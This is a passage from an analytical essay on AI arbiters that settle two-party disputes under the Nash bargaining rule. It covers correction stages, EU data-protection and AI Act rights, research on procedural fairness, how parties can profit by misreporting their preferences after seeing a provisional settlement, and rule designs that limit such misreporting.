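for values of $d$ up to 70. A fallback of 50 gives her a sixth of Y, as before. If she claims an offer worth 35 and Ben says she has none, the arbiter can note the disagreement and move on. It should run this check again after all the other corrections are in, since they could lower the threshold.

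If Ana claims a fallback of 50, someone has to decide between her figure and Ben's 0. Recording the midpoint, 25, would give Ben everything he asked for, because it leads to the same division as 0. A conditional settlement would work better, in which Ana gets a sixth of Y if she produces the offer letter by Friday, and otherwise the first division stands.

Ben can't answer without learning something about Ana's record, and she may not want him to know how good her alternative is. One solution is to tell him that she claims a better fallback and let a neutral person examine the letter. That protects her, but it gives him less to respond to.

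The language model that wrote the record is a poor choice to rule on such disputes because it may favor its own inference or whichever party argues more fluently. A human who starts from the arbiter's summary faces the problem that Gorer describes. It would be better to show that person the original interview and both parties' arguments before the arbiter's conclusion.

### Recomputing the settlement and closing the record

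Once the arbiter accepts a correction, it should compute the settlement again from the beginning. An alternative that might seem fairer to Ben is to start from the provisional settlement and share out only the improvement, which makes whatever each party had in that settlement its new fallback.

Take the record with Ana's weights reversed, which produced a settlement worth 25 to her and 50 to Ben. After her correction, the arbiter would look for the division that maximises

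$$(u_A-25)(u_B-50)$$

Starting from all of X for Ana and all of Y for Ben, it would move a further share $t$ of X to Ben. The product becomes

$$(45-70t)(10+40t)$$

which peaks at $t=11/56$, or about a fifth. Ana ends up with about 56 points and Ben with about 68. A fresh calculation gives her 70 and him 60. The correction has improved her position, but she still pays almost 14 points for an error that the arbiter has admitted. Ben receives part of what she loses because the mistaken settlement left him in a stronger position than she was in.

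If the arbiter calculates afresh, the order of the corrections also doesn't matter, provided that it uses the same final record each time. But if Ben waits to see what Ana's correction does before making his own, she will want to respond to his, and the exchange could go on indefinitely. Under a simple timetable, both parties would submit corrections by the same day, each would have one chance to reply, and the arbiter would recompute once. The Habermas Machine experiment also stopped after one round of criticism. Habermolt, by contrast, recomputes the group's position after an edit, though few users make edits.

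The arbiter also has to decide how to interpret a party's silence. At the WTO, an interim report becomes final if no one comments on it, which is sensible when governments' trained lawyers have read it in full. A private party's silence is weaker evidence of agreement, so the arbiter should at least ask a few direct questions before treating it as consent.

An exception for slips would be useful after the settlement is final, but it covers less in a preference model than in an ordinary award. If Ana said "seventy" in her interview and the table has 35, anyone can compare the two, and correcting the table is much like fixing a typing error. If the arbiter instead inferred 35 from what people like her usually want, there is no original to compare it with, and correcting it means reopening the decision. So before the record closes, the parties most need to check the entries that the arbiter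 inferred.

### Rights under European law

In the European Union, some parties have legal rights to see and correct their data, whatever procedure the arbiter's designers choose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only living people, so a company in a dispute can't rely on it. Article 15 gives a person the right to a copy of their personal data. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own.

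Ana's right to see her preference model almost certainly covers entries the AI guessed. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, and it lists "personal preferences" as an example. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person also count as personal data. An examiner's comments on a script were therefore personal data of both the candidate and the examiner.

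Correcting a guess is harder because, as the Court said in the same case, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't use Article 16 to replace wrong answers after an exam, because they correctly show what he knew that day, but he could use it if someone had mixed up the scripts. A weight that is meant to show what Ana wants is inaccurate if she doesn't want it, but an entry that only estimates what people like her want may be accurate even when she is an exception.

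Guidance that EU data protection authorities finalized in 2018 makes a similar point. A doctor's computer may put a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease, and this isn't an error just because he never develops it. An arbiter that clearly labels its guesses helps Ana notice them, but the operator could also use the label to argue that it doesn't have to change them. The guidance does say that the patient should be able to add a statement, but a statement helps a party to a dispute only if the arbiter takes it into account in the settlement.

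Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the operator relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article doesn't require the operator to show a draft or recompute anything, so an opportunity to object after the settlement might be enough.

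Article 22 might still apply to an AI arbiter if a human signs its decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives the score draws strongly on it. A human arbitrator who nearly always signs the AI's draft could be in a similar position to that lender. It is unclear how far this reasoning applies to arbitration.

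In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation could show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

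A sensitivity report gives Ana roughly that when it shows that she would receive X if her recorded weight on it were above 50. Her result also depends on Ben's weights, which are his personal data. Under the ruling, a company that objects to disclosure because of trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

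The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems listed in its Annex III. The list includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A recital limits the second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, which includes binding arbitration. An arbiter that simulates a bargain doesn't apply law to facts in the ordinary sense, so its operator could argue that it falls outside this entry.

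If an arbiter does fall within it, a person who believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights is entitled under Article 86 to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article gives no right to correct the AI's model or to have the decision made again.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027. The part of the Act containing Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether a party can use it before the rules for those systems apply.

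### Whether an accurate arbiter needs a correction stage

One view is that the correction stage is a repair for bad models, so designers should drop it when the models improve. If an arbiter's records of people's preferences were nearly always right, the stage would take time and mostly invite dishonest changes. Some honest changes would also do harm, as in the experiment by Vogel and colleagues in which people rejected photographs they had actually chosen.

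People care about being heard even when it doesn't change the result, which is a reason to give every party a right to speak. The parties' corrections are also part of the evidence needed to establish that the arbiter is accurate, but this is a weaker reason, because it would justify only checking a sample of cases.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested how having a say affects judgments of fairness. Students were about to do a work task with a production target. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some could do so only afterwards, when their views could not affect it, and a third group had no say. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

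This finding supports including a correction stage, preferably before the decision, even if the arbiter makes no mistakes. It is less clear how well it applies to a binding settlement. The students in the experiment had little at stake in a production target, and the person who set it listened to them, whereas Ana would be addressing a machine about something she might lose.

Studies give mixed results on whether being able to contest an automated decision makes it seem fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, presented 267 people with imagined loan decisions and found that the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight did. Vaccaro and colleagues, in their experiment on social media, compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and none made people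 see the system as fairer or more trustworthy. Perhaps an appeal seems more worthwhile to people imagining a loan decision than to people who expect a large company to ignore it.

The 1990 result also suggests that an operator could raise its fairness ratings by adding a comment box, even if it ignored what people wrote there. That may not work for long. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who suspected this spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict.

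*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the political theorist Volpe's deeper objection to the Habermas Machine, that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as an exercise of people's autonomy. A similar worry applies to an arbiter that treats everything Ana says as data for its estimate of her weights. She may want Ben to know why she needs X, and a better estimate wouldn't tell him. Passing her explanation on to him, if she agrees, would at least let her speak to the other party.

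An AI arbiter can show a party the effect of a correction more precisely than a human panel can. If Ana changes her weight on X from 35 to 70, the arbiter can display the settlement under each number. If she changes it from 60 to 70, the arbiter can tell her that it accepted the change but that the division is the same for any weight of 50 or more. This may disappoint her, but she can check it by trying other numbers.

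The operator can also test whether the whole stage has any effect, as Tessler and colleagues tested theirs. For each dispute in a sample, it would compute two settlements, one with the parties' corrections and one without, and ask both parties which they prefer before telling them which is which. It would need to count both parties' answers, because a correction that only moves points from Ben to Ana would please her whether or not it was true.

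## Why a party that has seen the settlement may gain by misreporting

These procedures help Ana if she reports her preferences truthfully. But once she has seen a provisional settlement, she may do better by replacing the arbiter's error with a false report.

### A lie that pays better than the truth

In the earlier example where the record reverses Ana's weights, with 35 for X and 65 for Y, the provisional settlement gives Ben all of X and one sixth of Y. This leaves Ana with 25 points.

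Suppose Ana knows that the arbiter follows the Nash rule and that Ben would get nothing without a settlement. She can then work out Ben's weights from the division. If his weight on X is $b$, and the rule gives him all of X and a share $t$ of Y, then it chose $t$ to maximise

$$65(1-t)\,\bigl(b+(100-b)t\bigr)$$

which happens when

$$\frac{b}{100-b}=1-2t$$

Ben's share of Y is one sixth, so the ratio of his weights is 1 − 2 × 1/6 = 2/3, and the weights must be 40 and 60. The calculation doesn't use Ana's own recorded weight, so she could do it without having seen her record.

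She can now work out what each possible correction would bring her.

| Weights Ana claims for X and Y | Ana's share | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 65 (no correction) | Five sixths of Y | 25 | 50 |
| 39 and 61 | Five sixths of Y | 25 | 50 |
| 41 and 59 | All of X, about 15 percent of Y | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| 45 and 55 | All of X, one eleventh of Y | 72.7 | 54.5 |
| 70 and 30 (the truth) | All of X | 70 | 60 |
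| 90 and 10 | All of X | 70 | 60 |

The best of these claims is 41 and 59. It makes Ana appear to care slightly more about X than Ben does, so the rule gives her X. But it also makes X look like a poor prize for her, worth only 41 points when Ben is getting 60 from Y. The rule therefore compensates her with some of Y. If her share of Y is $s$, it maximises

$$(41+59s)\cdot 60(1-s)$$

which peaks at $s=9/59$, or about 15 percent. Compared with an honest correction, the lie gains Ana almost 5 points and costs Ben about 9.

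Ana gains by pretending to want X less than she does. Someone looking for lies would probably expect her to exaggerate instead, but a claim of 90 has the same result as the truth.

Ana's lie is also hard to spot. It changes her recorded weight on X by 6 points, while the honest correction changes it by 35, so an arbiter suspicious of large corrections would accept the lie but question the honest correction. The lie also fits the arbiter's mistaken view that she prefers Y. Ben gets 50.9 points instead of the 50 in the provisional settlement, so the lie looks to him like a small improvement. He would object only if he knew that an honest correction would have given him 60.

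### What seeing the settlement adds

Before she saw the settlement, Ana could only guess Ben's weights. If she had guessed slightly too low and claimed 39 for X, she would have stayed at 25 points. Claiming 41 would earn her 4.6 points more than honesty if Ben's weight on X is below 41, but about 44 points less if it is slightly above. The lie is worth the risk only if she is more than 90 percent sure that his weight is below 41, so without the provisional settlement she would be wiser to tell the truth.

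Ana could learn this much about Ben only because the arbiter had her weights wrong. If it had recorded her true weights, the provisional settlement would have given her all of X and Ben all of Y. The rule makes that division whenever Ben's weight on X is 50 or less, so she would have learned little about where his weight fell in that range.

Some of the tools that help an honest party would also give Ana this information without any algebra. She could read the threshold from a sensitivity report showing that her settlement is the same for any weight below 40. If the arbiter lets her try different numbers and see the result, she can find the threshold by halving the range each time, which takes at most six trials for a whole number between 1 and 50. A party that can't do the calculation could also ask a chatbot to do it.

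Her inference depends on what she knows about Ben's fallback. If Ben had an outside offer worth 10 points and weights of 46 and 54, the arbiter would have proposed the same division. Ana would wrongly conclude that his weights were 40 and 60, claim 41 for X, and stay at 25 points.

### Inventing a better fallback

Ana could instead correct her weights honestly and lie about her fallback, which is really 0. As with a real offer, claims of up to 40 make no difference. For a claim $d$ above 40, the Nash rule gives her $50+d/2$ points and Ben $100-d$, so each extra point she claims raises her score by half a point and lowers his by one. A claim of 50 gives her 75 points and Ben 50, and a claim of 80 gives her 90 and Ben 20.

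Ana can overstate her fallback without knowing Ben's weights. Under the Nash rule, a higher claimed fallback never reduces a party's share as long as a settlement still exists, so she knows which way to lie before she has seen anything. But a false weight helps her only if it falls in a narrow range that depends on Ben's preferences.

Ana risks claiming too much. Suppose Ben has a real outside offer worth 30 points, and the arbiter has recorded it. If Ana claims an offer worth more than 85, no division satisfies both fallbacks. The arbiter announces that there is no settlement, Ben takes his offer, and Ana gets nothing, because the offer she claimed doesn't exist. A provisional settlement gives her only a rough guide to how far she can go. It shows that Ben's recorded fallback is worth no more to him than his share, because the rule never leaves a party below its fallback.

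A lie about an outside offer is easier to catch than a false weight, because the arbiter can ask Ana for evidence. But Ana's best false weight leaves Ben with about 50 points, while a false offer could take nearly everything from him.

### What bargaining theory predicts

Economists have studied this kind of misreporting since the 1970s. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining*, considered two people who use the Nash rule to divide a single good, such as a sum of money. Each reports a utility function, which states how much satisfaction they would get from any amount. The reports can be false, but they must be concave, meaning that an extra dollar never brings more satisfaction than the one before it. They showed that, whatever the other person reports, each person does best to claim that every dollar brings the same satisfaction. If both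 do so, they split the money equally.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100. Ana's satisfaction grows with the square root of her share, and Ben says his grows in proportion to his share. If Ana reports honestly, the rule gives her only about $33, because each extra dollar adds less to her satisfaction than the one before. If she claims that every dollar matters equally to her, she gets $50.

An arbiter that records only weights prevents this lie, because a weighted sum gives every slice of a good the same value. But it also records everyone's preferences as if they had told the lie. People whose satisfaction levels off can't say so, and the arbiter may miss trades that would suit them.

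Joel Sobel extended the analysis to several goods in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981). He looked for equilibria, which are sets of reports where neither person can gain by changing only their own report. He found that the resulting divisions include those a competitive market would produce if both people traded on their true preferences and started with equal incomes, so two people who both lie can end up with a fair division.

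This can happen to Ana and Ben. In a market where X and Y had the same price and each person could afford exactly one good, Ana would buy X and Ben would buy Y. The Nash rule would give the same division if Ana claimed weights of 50 for X and 50 for Y, and Ben claimed 49 for X and 51 for Y. Both claims are false, but neither person could gain by changing their own weights, and each gets what honest reports would have given them.

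Other equilibria are less even. If Ana claims 41 for X and Ben reports his true 40, she gets 74.6 points and he gets 50.9. If Ana reports her true 70 and Ben claims 69, she gets about 51 and he gets 71. In all three cases, each gets at least 50 points, which is what half of each good would be worth to them. So lying about weights alone doesn't leave either party badly off here, provided they reach an equilibrium. But it makes the records unreliable as evidence of what either party wants, which matters if the arbiter reuses them in later disputes.

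A different rule might remove these particular incentives, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some cost is often unavoidable. In their model, a seller owns one item that a buyer may want. Each knows what it is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, and either person could turn out to value the item more. They proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

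- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- Each person does best to report honestly if the other does.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.

If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. This loses about 16 percent of the gains from trade that would be possible if both values were known.

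The theorem doesn't apply directly to Ana and Ben, who are dividing two goods without money. Binding arbitration can also relax the third condition, because the parties give up the right to walk away once they have agreed to arbitrate. But one of them may then have to accept less than it could have had elsewhere. The theorem matters here mainly because it covers every possible procedure, so a designer can't assume that a cleverer formula would remove the problem without creating another drawback.

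### When the parties correct in turn

Ben can lie as well, and the order in which he and Ana correct their weights can matter more than the size of their lies. Suppose Ana honestly corrects her weights to 70 and 30. The arbiter tells Ben about the change so that he can respond, and he then claims weights of 69 and 31. The rule gives him all of Y and more than a quarter of X. He gets 71 points instead of 60, and she drops from 70 to about 51.

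Ana can't undo this by changing her weights again. Any claim above 69 leaves the division unchanged, and any claim below 69 makes it worse for her. But if she had begun with the false claim of 41 and 59, Ben could not have gained by changing his weights, and she would have kept her 74.6 points. So an honest person who expects the other side to lie has a reason to lie first, and Ana might do so even if Ben never intended to cheat.

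Computer scientists have studied a similar process in elections, called iterative voting, in which voters see the current result and may change their vote if doing so gets them a better outcome. In *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010) studied elections where each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. They found that voters eventually reach a point where nobody wants to change their vote, provided that they change votes one at a time, they always make the change that helps them most, and a fixed rule breaks ties. If voters change their votes simultaneously, the process may never settle.

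The outcome depends on the voting rule too. Lev and Rosenschein (2012), in *Convergence of Iterative Voting*, found that the process also settles when each person votes against one candidate, but may cycle endlessly under the Borda count, in which voters rank all the candidates and higher ranks earn more points. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, studied how good the eventual winner is by the voters' true preferences, with very positive results for ordinary one-vote elections and very negative results for Borda. An arbiter's designer therefore can't assume that repeated corrections will settle, or that the result will be good if they do.

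When Ana and Ben correct only their weights and use whole numbers, they stop quickly in both of the cases above. But Ana's final score differs by about 24 points depending on whether she began with the truth or a lie, so a process that settles can still reward strategic reporting.

False fallbacks add the risk that there will be no settlement at all. Suppose Ana and Ben both have nothing to fall back on, but on the same day she claims a fallback worth 80 points and he claims one worth 45. Any division that gives her 80 points leaves him with at most 40, so the arbiter finds no settlement and both get nothing. If Ben sees her claim first, he can claim 39. The arbiter then gives her about 80 points and him 39.5, compared with the 20 he would have received if he had said nothing. Taking turns avoids that failure here, but it rewards Ana for making an aggressive claim first.

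### What people do with a provisional result

These calculations assume that people understand the rule and use it to their advantage. The closest field evidence on whether they do comes from West Point, the US military academy, which assigns graduating cadets to Army branches such as aviation or engineering. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, studied how the academy did this for the class of 2020. Cadets ranked 17 branches and could improve their chance of getting into any of them by volunteering to serve three extra years there.

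The Army could require the extra years for at most a quarter of the places in each branch, and it imposed them on the lowest-priority volunteers first, so some cadets could gain by misreporting their willingness to serve longer. Military Intelligence had 58 places, and 92 cadets volunteered to serve longer there. A high-priority cadet could volunteer, move ahead of others and probably never have to serve the extra time. In Engineering, which had 139 places and 49 volunteers, some strong cadets could gain by hiding their willingness, because they would probably get in anyway and the Army might hold them to the extra years if they volunteered.

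West Point then gave the cadets something very like a provisional settlement. It collected preliminary rankings, ran the assignment, told the cadets which branch they would have received, and gave them six days to revise their rankings. In the published version of the study, Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2024) quote an Army leader who thought the transparency was good but added, "I just don't know what 21-year-olds will do with that information."

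The cadets' final rankings led to fewer cases in which someone had to serve extra years but would have got the same branch without volunteering, and fewer in which a cadet visibly lost out to someone with lower priority. This suggests that some cadets adjusted their reports to suit the rule. But they had had a month to learn about the branches, so some may instead have changed their minds.

To separate these explanations, Greenberg and colleagues looked at the class of 2021, whose cadets submitted both preliminary and final rankings. The Army had by then adopted a strategy-proof rule, so these cadets had no reason to misreport. When the researchers applied the 2020 rule to both sets of rankings, the number of such cases changed only modestly. Ordinary changes of mind therefore don't seem to explain most of what happened in 2020.

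The comparison has some weaknesses. It involves two different groups of cadets, and the researchers had to construct the reports that an honest cadet in the class of 2021 would have made under the old rule. They also counted problems in the assignments, not lies. Cases in which a cadet gained a branch by volunteering for extra years but then didn't have to serve them also became rarer, though one might expect more of them if cadets had mainly learned to bluff. The revisions look more like attempts to avoid being hurt by the rule than attempts to exploit it, but the counts aren't enough to be sure.

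Many cadets also misunderstood the rule. In a survey with a 98 percent response rate, only 39 percent correctly described when the Army would require a volunteer to serve the extra years. Another 43 percent thought the Army would do this only if the cadet had needed to volunteer to get the branch. One cadet complained that the simulation had "just created chaos" and panicked people into volunteering. Parties to a settlement may likewise respond to a provisional result with corrections that are neither honest nor in their own interest.

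Evidence from schools suggests that revising benefits some people more than others. *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms* (Dur, Hammond and Morrill, 2018) studied applications to special-programme public schools in Wake County, North Carolina. The application website showed how many pupils had ranked each school first so far, and families could change their choices until the deadline. The paper treated repeated visits to the site as a sign that a family was choosing strategically. Pupils from these families were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get a place at one of their preferred schools, because they systematically avoided the most popular schools.

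Families who make repeated visits may also be more organised in general, so strategy may not explain the whole difference. But the difference suggests a fairness problem that the example of Ana and Ben doesn't show. If one party has a lawyer or a good AI adviser and the other doesn't, only the first may notice that it could gain from a small false correction. The other will tell the truth and get a worse settlement as a result.

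In Inner Mongolia, a region of China, university applicants have been able to apply online to one university at a time, see in real time where they ranked among its applicants, and switch until a deadline. Students with higher exam scores had earlier deadlines, which gave those below them time to respond to their final choices. In *Time-Constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (2022), Chen, Pereyra and Zhu found that the time limits could still prevent a stable outcome, with some students gaining and others losing. A student whose place disappeared in the last few minutes might not have time to find another.

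A student who switches there may be honest, since students name only one university at a time and may want the best one available. The evidence is more relevant to the timetable for corrections. If Ana and Ben can revise until a fixed moment, each has a reason to wait until the other can no longer respond. Waiting would have suited Ben in the example where he answered Ana's honest 70 with a false 69.

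### Exaggeration in AI deliberations

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of exaggeration in an experiment with 5,947 discussions among AI agents representing simulated people. Each group divided a budget among four priorities, such as different ways to protect privacy from AI. After each round, another AI drafted a budget, and the agents could respond to it in the next round.

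The researchers randomly varied the instructions that the simulated people gave their agents. Some agents were not told to use numbers, some were told to argue for the person's preferred percentages, and others were told to wait for the group's first draft and then ask for more than the person wanted. If the person wanted 60 percent for a priority and the draft gave it 40, the agent might say it needed 100. This closely resembles a strategic correction, since the agent saw a provisional result and then overstated its demand to pull it towards the person's true preference.

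When Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment using only Google's Gemini models as the agents, both kinds of numerical demand brought the final budget closer to what the person wanted. On a scale from 0 to 100, the final budget's similarity to the person's own averaged 73.5 when agents had no instruction to use numbers, 75.9 with accurate numbers and 75.6 with exaggerated ones. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

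This is mildly encouraging, because exaggerating worked no better than telling the truth. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. The agents that exaggerated had to wait for the first draft before asking for more, while the accurate ones could state their numbers from the start, and the delay may have reduced the exaggerating agents' influence. The exaggerated demands were also crude. The AI that wrote the budget had no fixed formula, so the agents couldn't calculate the best false number as Ana can under the Nash rule, where wild exaggeration gains her nothing but a precise understatement benefits her.

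Agents could also gain influence without lying. In the Gemini experiment, each additional 10 words per message raised the similarity score by 0.36 points. At that rate, an agent that wrote 100 words instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than it would gain from stating its numbers. Agents that spoke last in each round scored an average of 75.7, against 73.9 for those that spoke first. An arbiter that bargains in free text may therefore reward a truthful correction for being long or late. A fixed formula avoids this, but makes it easier to calculate which lie would gain the most.

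The same researchers ran a separate study in which 746 people each tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, they discussed it directly with AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, using their interview and four simulated ones. The third arrangement is the closest to an AI arbiter, and it received the lowest average satisfaction rating, 6.1 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 7.6 for direct discussion.

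That study didn't test exaggeration, and the researchers told the agents not to deceive anyone. But 80 percent of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

Before and after each process, participants also stated how they would divide the budget themselves. Their answers changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they joined the discussion. They had no obvious reason to misreport, so much of the change was probably honest, either because they had learned something or because they were unsure to begin with. Ana's profitable lie would change her recorded weight on X by only 6 points, well within the range of sincere changes.

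## Rules that limit strategic correction

Since an arbiter can't recognise a strategic correction by its size, its designers have to make such corrections impossible, risky or unprofitable. Nobody seems to have tried this with an AI arbiter, but economists have designed rules against misreporting for auctions, courts and the division of goods, and several of those rules could apply here too.

A good rule has to work in two cases. In the first, Ana's record is accurate, so she has no errors to correct, but falsely claiming 41 for X would raise her from 70 points to about 74.6. In the second, the arbiter has reversed her weights and left her with 25 points, and she can either correct them honestly or make the same false claim.

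Even Ben is slightly better off with her lie about weights than with the arbiter's original mistake, so a rule that prevents such lies by making errors harder to fix may hurt both of them. Invented outside offers hurt him far more than lies about weights do.

### Closing the record before there is a result

An arbiter can have the parties confirm their records before it computes anything, much as users of the AI Arbitrator confirm its summaries before there is a draft award. Ana can still change 35 to 70, but she can no longer work out Ben's weights from a provisional settlement. Claiming 41 is therefore worth the risk only if she is already more than 90 percent sure that his weight on X is lower.

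Some parties will be that sure; a divorcing couple, for example, may know each other's wishes better than any arbiter could. Ana can also invent an outside offer without knowing Ben's weights, so closing the record early does little to prevent that lie, which is the more harmful one.

If the record closes before the parties see the settlement, they cannot correct errors that become visible only in the result. Suppose Ana would notice the reversed weights half the time from the record alone, and 80 percent of the time if she also saw the settlement, but would then always claim 41 instead of 70. Closing the record would lower her average from about 65 points to 47.5 and raise Ben's from about 51 to 55.

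The arbiter might get most of both benefits by showing Ana results against invented opponents, from which she would learn nothing about Ben. With her reversed record and an opponent whose weights are 60 and 40, she would see herself getting all of Y and none of X. Against one with weights of 20 and 80, she would get X and some of Y, and a delivery date printed beside X might remind her of her Monday deadline.

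### Holding parties to their earlier answers

Bidders in a long auction also like to see what others do before revealing what they want. Auctioneers discourage this with activity rules, which limit a bidder's later bids based on its earlier ones. In American spectrum auctions, a bidder that bids on too few licences in the early rounds can't bid on as many later. Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom (2006) proposed a stricter rule in *The Clock-Proxy Auction*. Under it, a bidder that chose licence B over licence A can't switch to A after B has become cheaper relative to A, because the two choices don't fit any fixed set of values.

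An arbiter could similarly reject any correction that contradicts what a party said in its interview. Suppose Ana said she would take all of X over all of Y, and the arbiter recorded this correctly. If she later falsely claimed a weight of 41 on X, the arbiter would reject the correction.

But suppose the arbiter reversed her weights because it misunderstood that answer. Its notes would show that she prefers Y, which is consistent with any weight on X below 50. The rule would then reject her true weight of 70 and accept the false 41. If Ana were honest, she would stay at 25 points, and she could improve her settlement only by lying.

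Honest people also contradict themselves, as most of the Wharton students did, so a strict consistency rule would catch far more confused people than dishonest ones. The rule should apply only to answers that the party gave and can play back, not to the arbiter's inferences. Even then, if a party knows that its first answers will be binding, it has a reason to misreport its preferences in the interview, before the arbiter has anything accurate to compare later claims with.

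### Asking for evidence

Evidence works best for outside offers. Since a better fallback never reduces a party's share under the Nash rule, Ana has no reason to hide an offer. The arbiter can therefore treat a party that shows no letter as having no offer, and Ben doesn't have to prove that Ana has none. This rule disadvantages an honest party whose offer was only a conversation, or whose offer would be withdrawn if it became known. A letter also doesn't show how many points the offer is worth to Ana.

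Designers usually rely on the revelation principle, which holds that anything a procedure can achieve can also be achieved by one that asks people for the truth and gives them an incentive to tell it. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied when the principle still holds if the claims a person can make depend on what is true of that person. The principle can fail when evidence can be partly faked, so that people can tell small lies but not large ones.

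Suppose a friendly buyer will write a letter overstating any offer by up to 10 points. A party with a fallback of 40 can then pass for one with 50, and a party with 50 can pass for one with 60, but a party with 40 can't pass for one with 60. If the arbiter takes letters at face value, everyone has a reason to inflate theirs. If it subtracts 10 from every letter, its records are accurate for parties who inflated by the full 10, but it penalises anyone who was honest. For example, if Ana has a real offer worth 50 and submits an honest letter, the arbiter records 40 and she gets 70 points instead of 75.

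Checking letters takes time, so an arbiter may not want to check them all. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers how an owner should give away a single item when every candidate wants it and checking a candidate's claim is expensive. In the best procedure, a favoured candidate gets the item without a check unless someone else makes a strong enough claim. In that case, the owner checks the strongest claim, after allowing for the cost of checking it, and gives that candidate the item if the claim is true.

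An arbiter could likewise keep its existing record unless a party claims an offer large enough to change the settlement. With both parties' weights correct, that means an offer worth more than 40 points to Ana. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, a candidate caught lying loses the item, but if the arbiter only rejects Ana's false claim, she still gets her 70 points and so risks nothing by lying. Suppose the arbiter checks a quarter of such claims. A false claim of 80 gains her 20 points three times out of four, so the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 60 points to deter her. That would be harsh for someone who had misread an offer, and checking every claim that would change the result seems better.

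### Asking new questions instead of accepting edits

Ana cannot prove her weights with a letter, but instead of letting her enter numbers, the arbiter can infer her weights from her choices between packages it selects. In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) designed a system of this kind for Wharton's method of assigning courses. They meant it to correct honest mistakes, not to catch liars.

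Students first score courses as before. The system trains a separate model of each student on those scores, estimates each course's price in the play money students spend, and finds the affordable timetable with the highest predicted score. The student then compares that timetable with others, and the system retrains the model on the answer and looks for the next promising timetable. It keeps the timetables in order of preference. To place a new one, the student compares it with one near the middle of the list, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Each answer therefore settles several other comparisons, which the student doesn't have to make.

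In the paper's worked example, a student values four courses at 85, 70, 50 and 40 but reports 75, 77, 42 and 45. She can take two courses, but her budget doesn't cover the first two together. Her reported scores would get her the second and fourth, which are worth 110 to her. When the system asks, she says she would prefer the first and fourth, so the model raises its value for the first course and lowers it for the second. After one more answer, and without her editing any scores, the model arrives at the first and third courses, which are worth 135 to her and are the best pair within her budget.

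Soumalias and colleagues tested the system on simulated students who made reporting mistakes like those in Budish and Kessler's experiment. They measured each timetable's value as a percentage of the average that students would have got if the system had known everyone's full preferences. Ten well-chosen questions raised the average from 79.3 to 87.6 percent, and the worst-off student's result from 41.5 to 52.2 percent. Ten random questions raised the average only to 79.9 percent. The well-chosen questions were informative because the model predicted only about 50 to 60 percent of the answers correctly.

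The simulated students answered every question correctly in these tests, although the reported gains remained large in a further test with many wrong answers. Better information didn't help everyone. When one student answered ten questions and nobody else answered any, that student preferred the resulting timetable 78.5 percent of the time and the old one 10.4 percent of the time.

For Ana, a single question could be enough. If she says she would take all of X over all of Y, her weight on X must be above 50, and every weight in that range gives her the right settlement. To pass for someone with a weight of 41, she would have to choose Y on that question, then choose all of X over two thirds of Y on a second. The arbiter could then conclude only that her weight is between 40 and 50. If it recorded 45, she would get 72.7 points, so the lie would gain her less than 3 points. More questions close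 to the threshold would let her convey her false weight more precisely, which is a reason to stop asking once the honest answer is clear.

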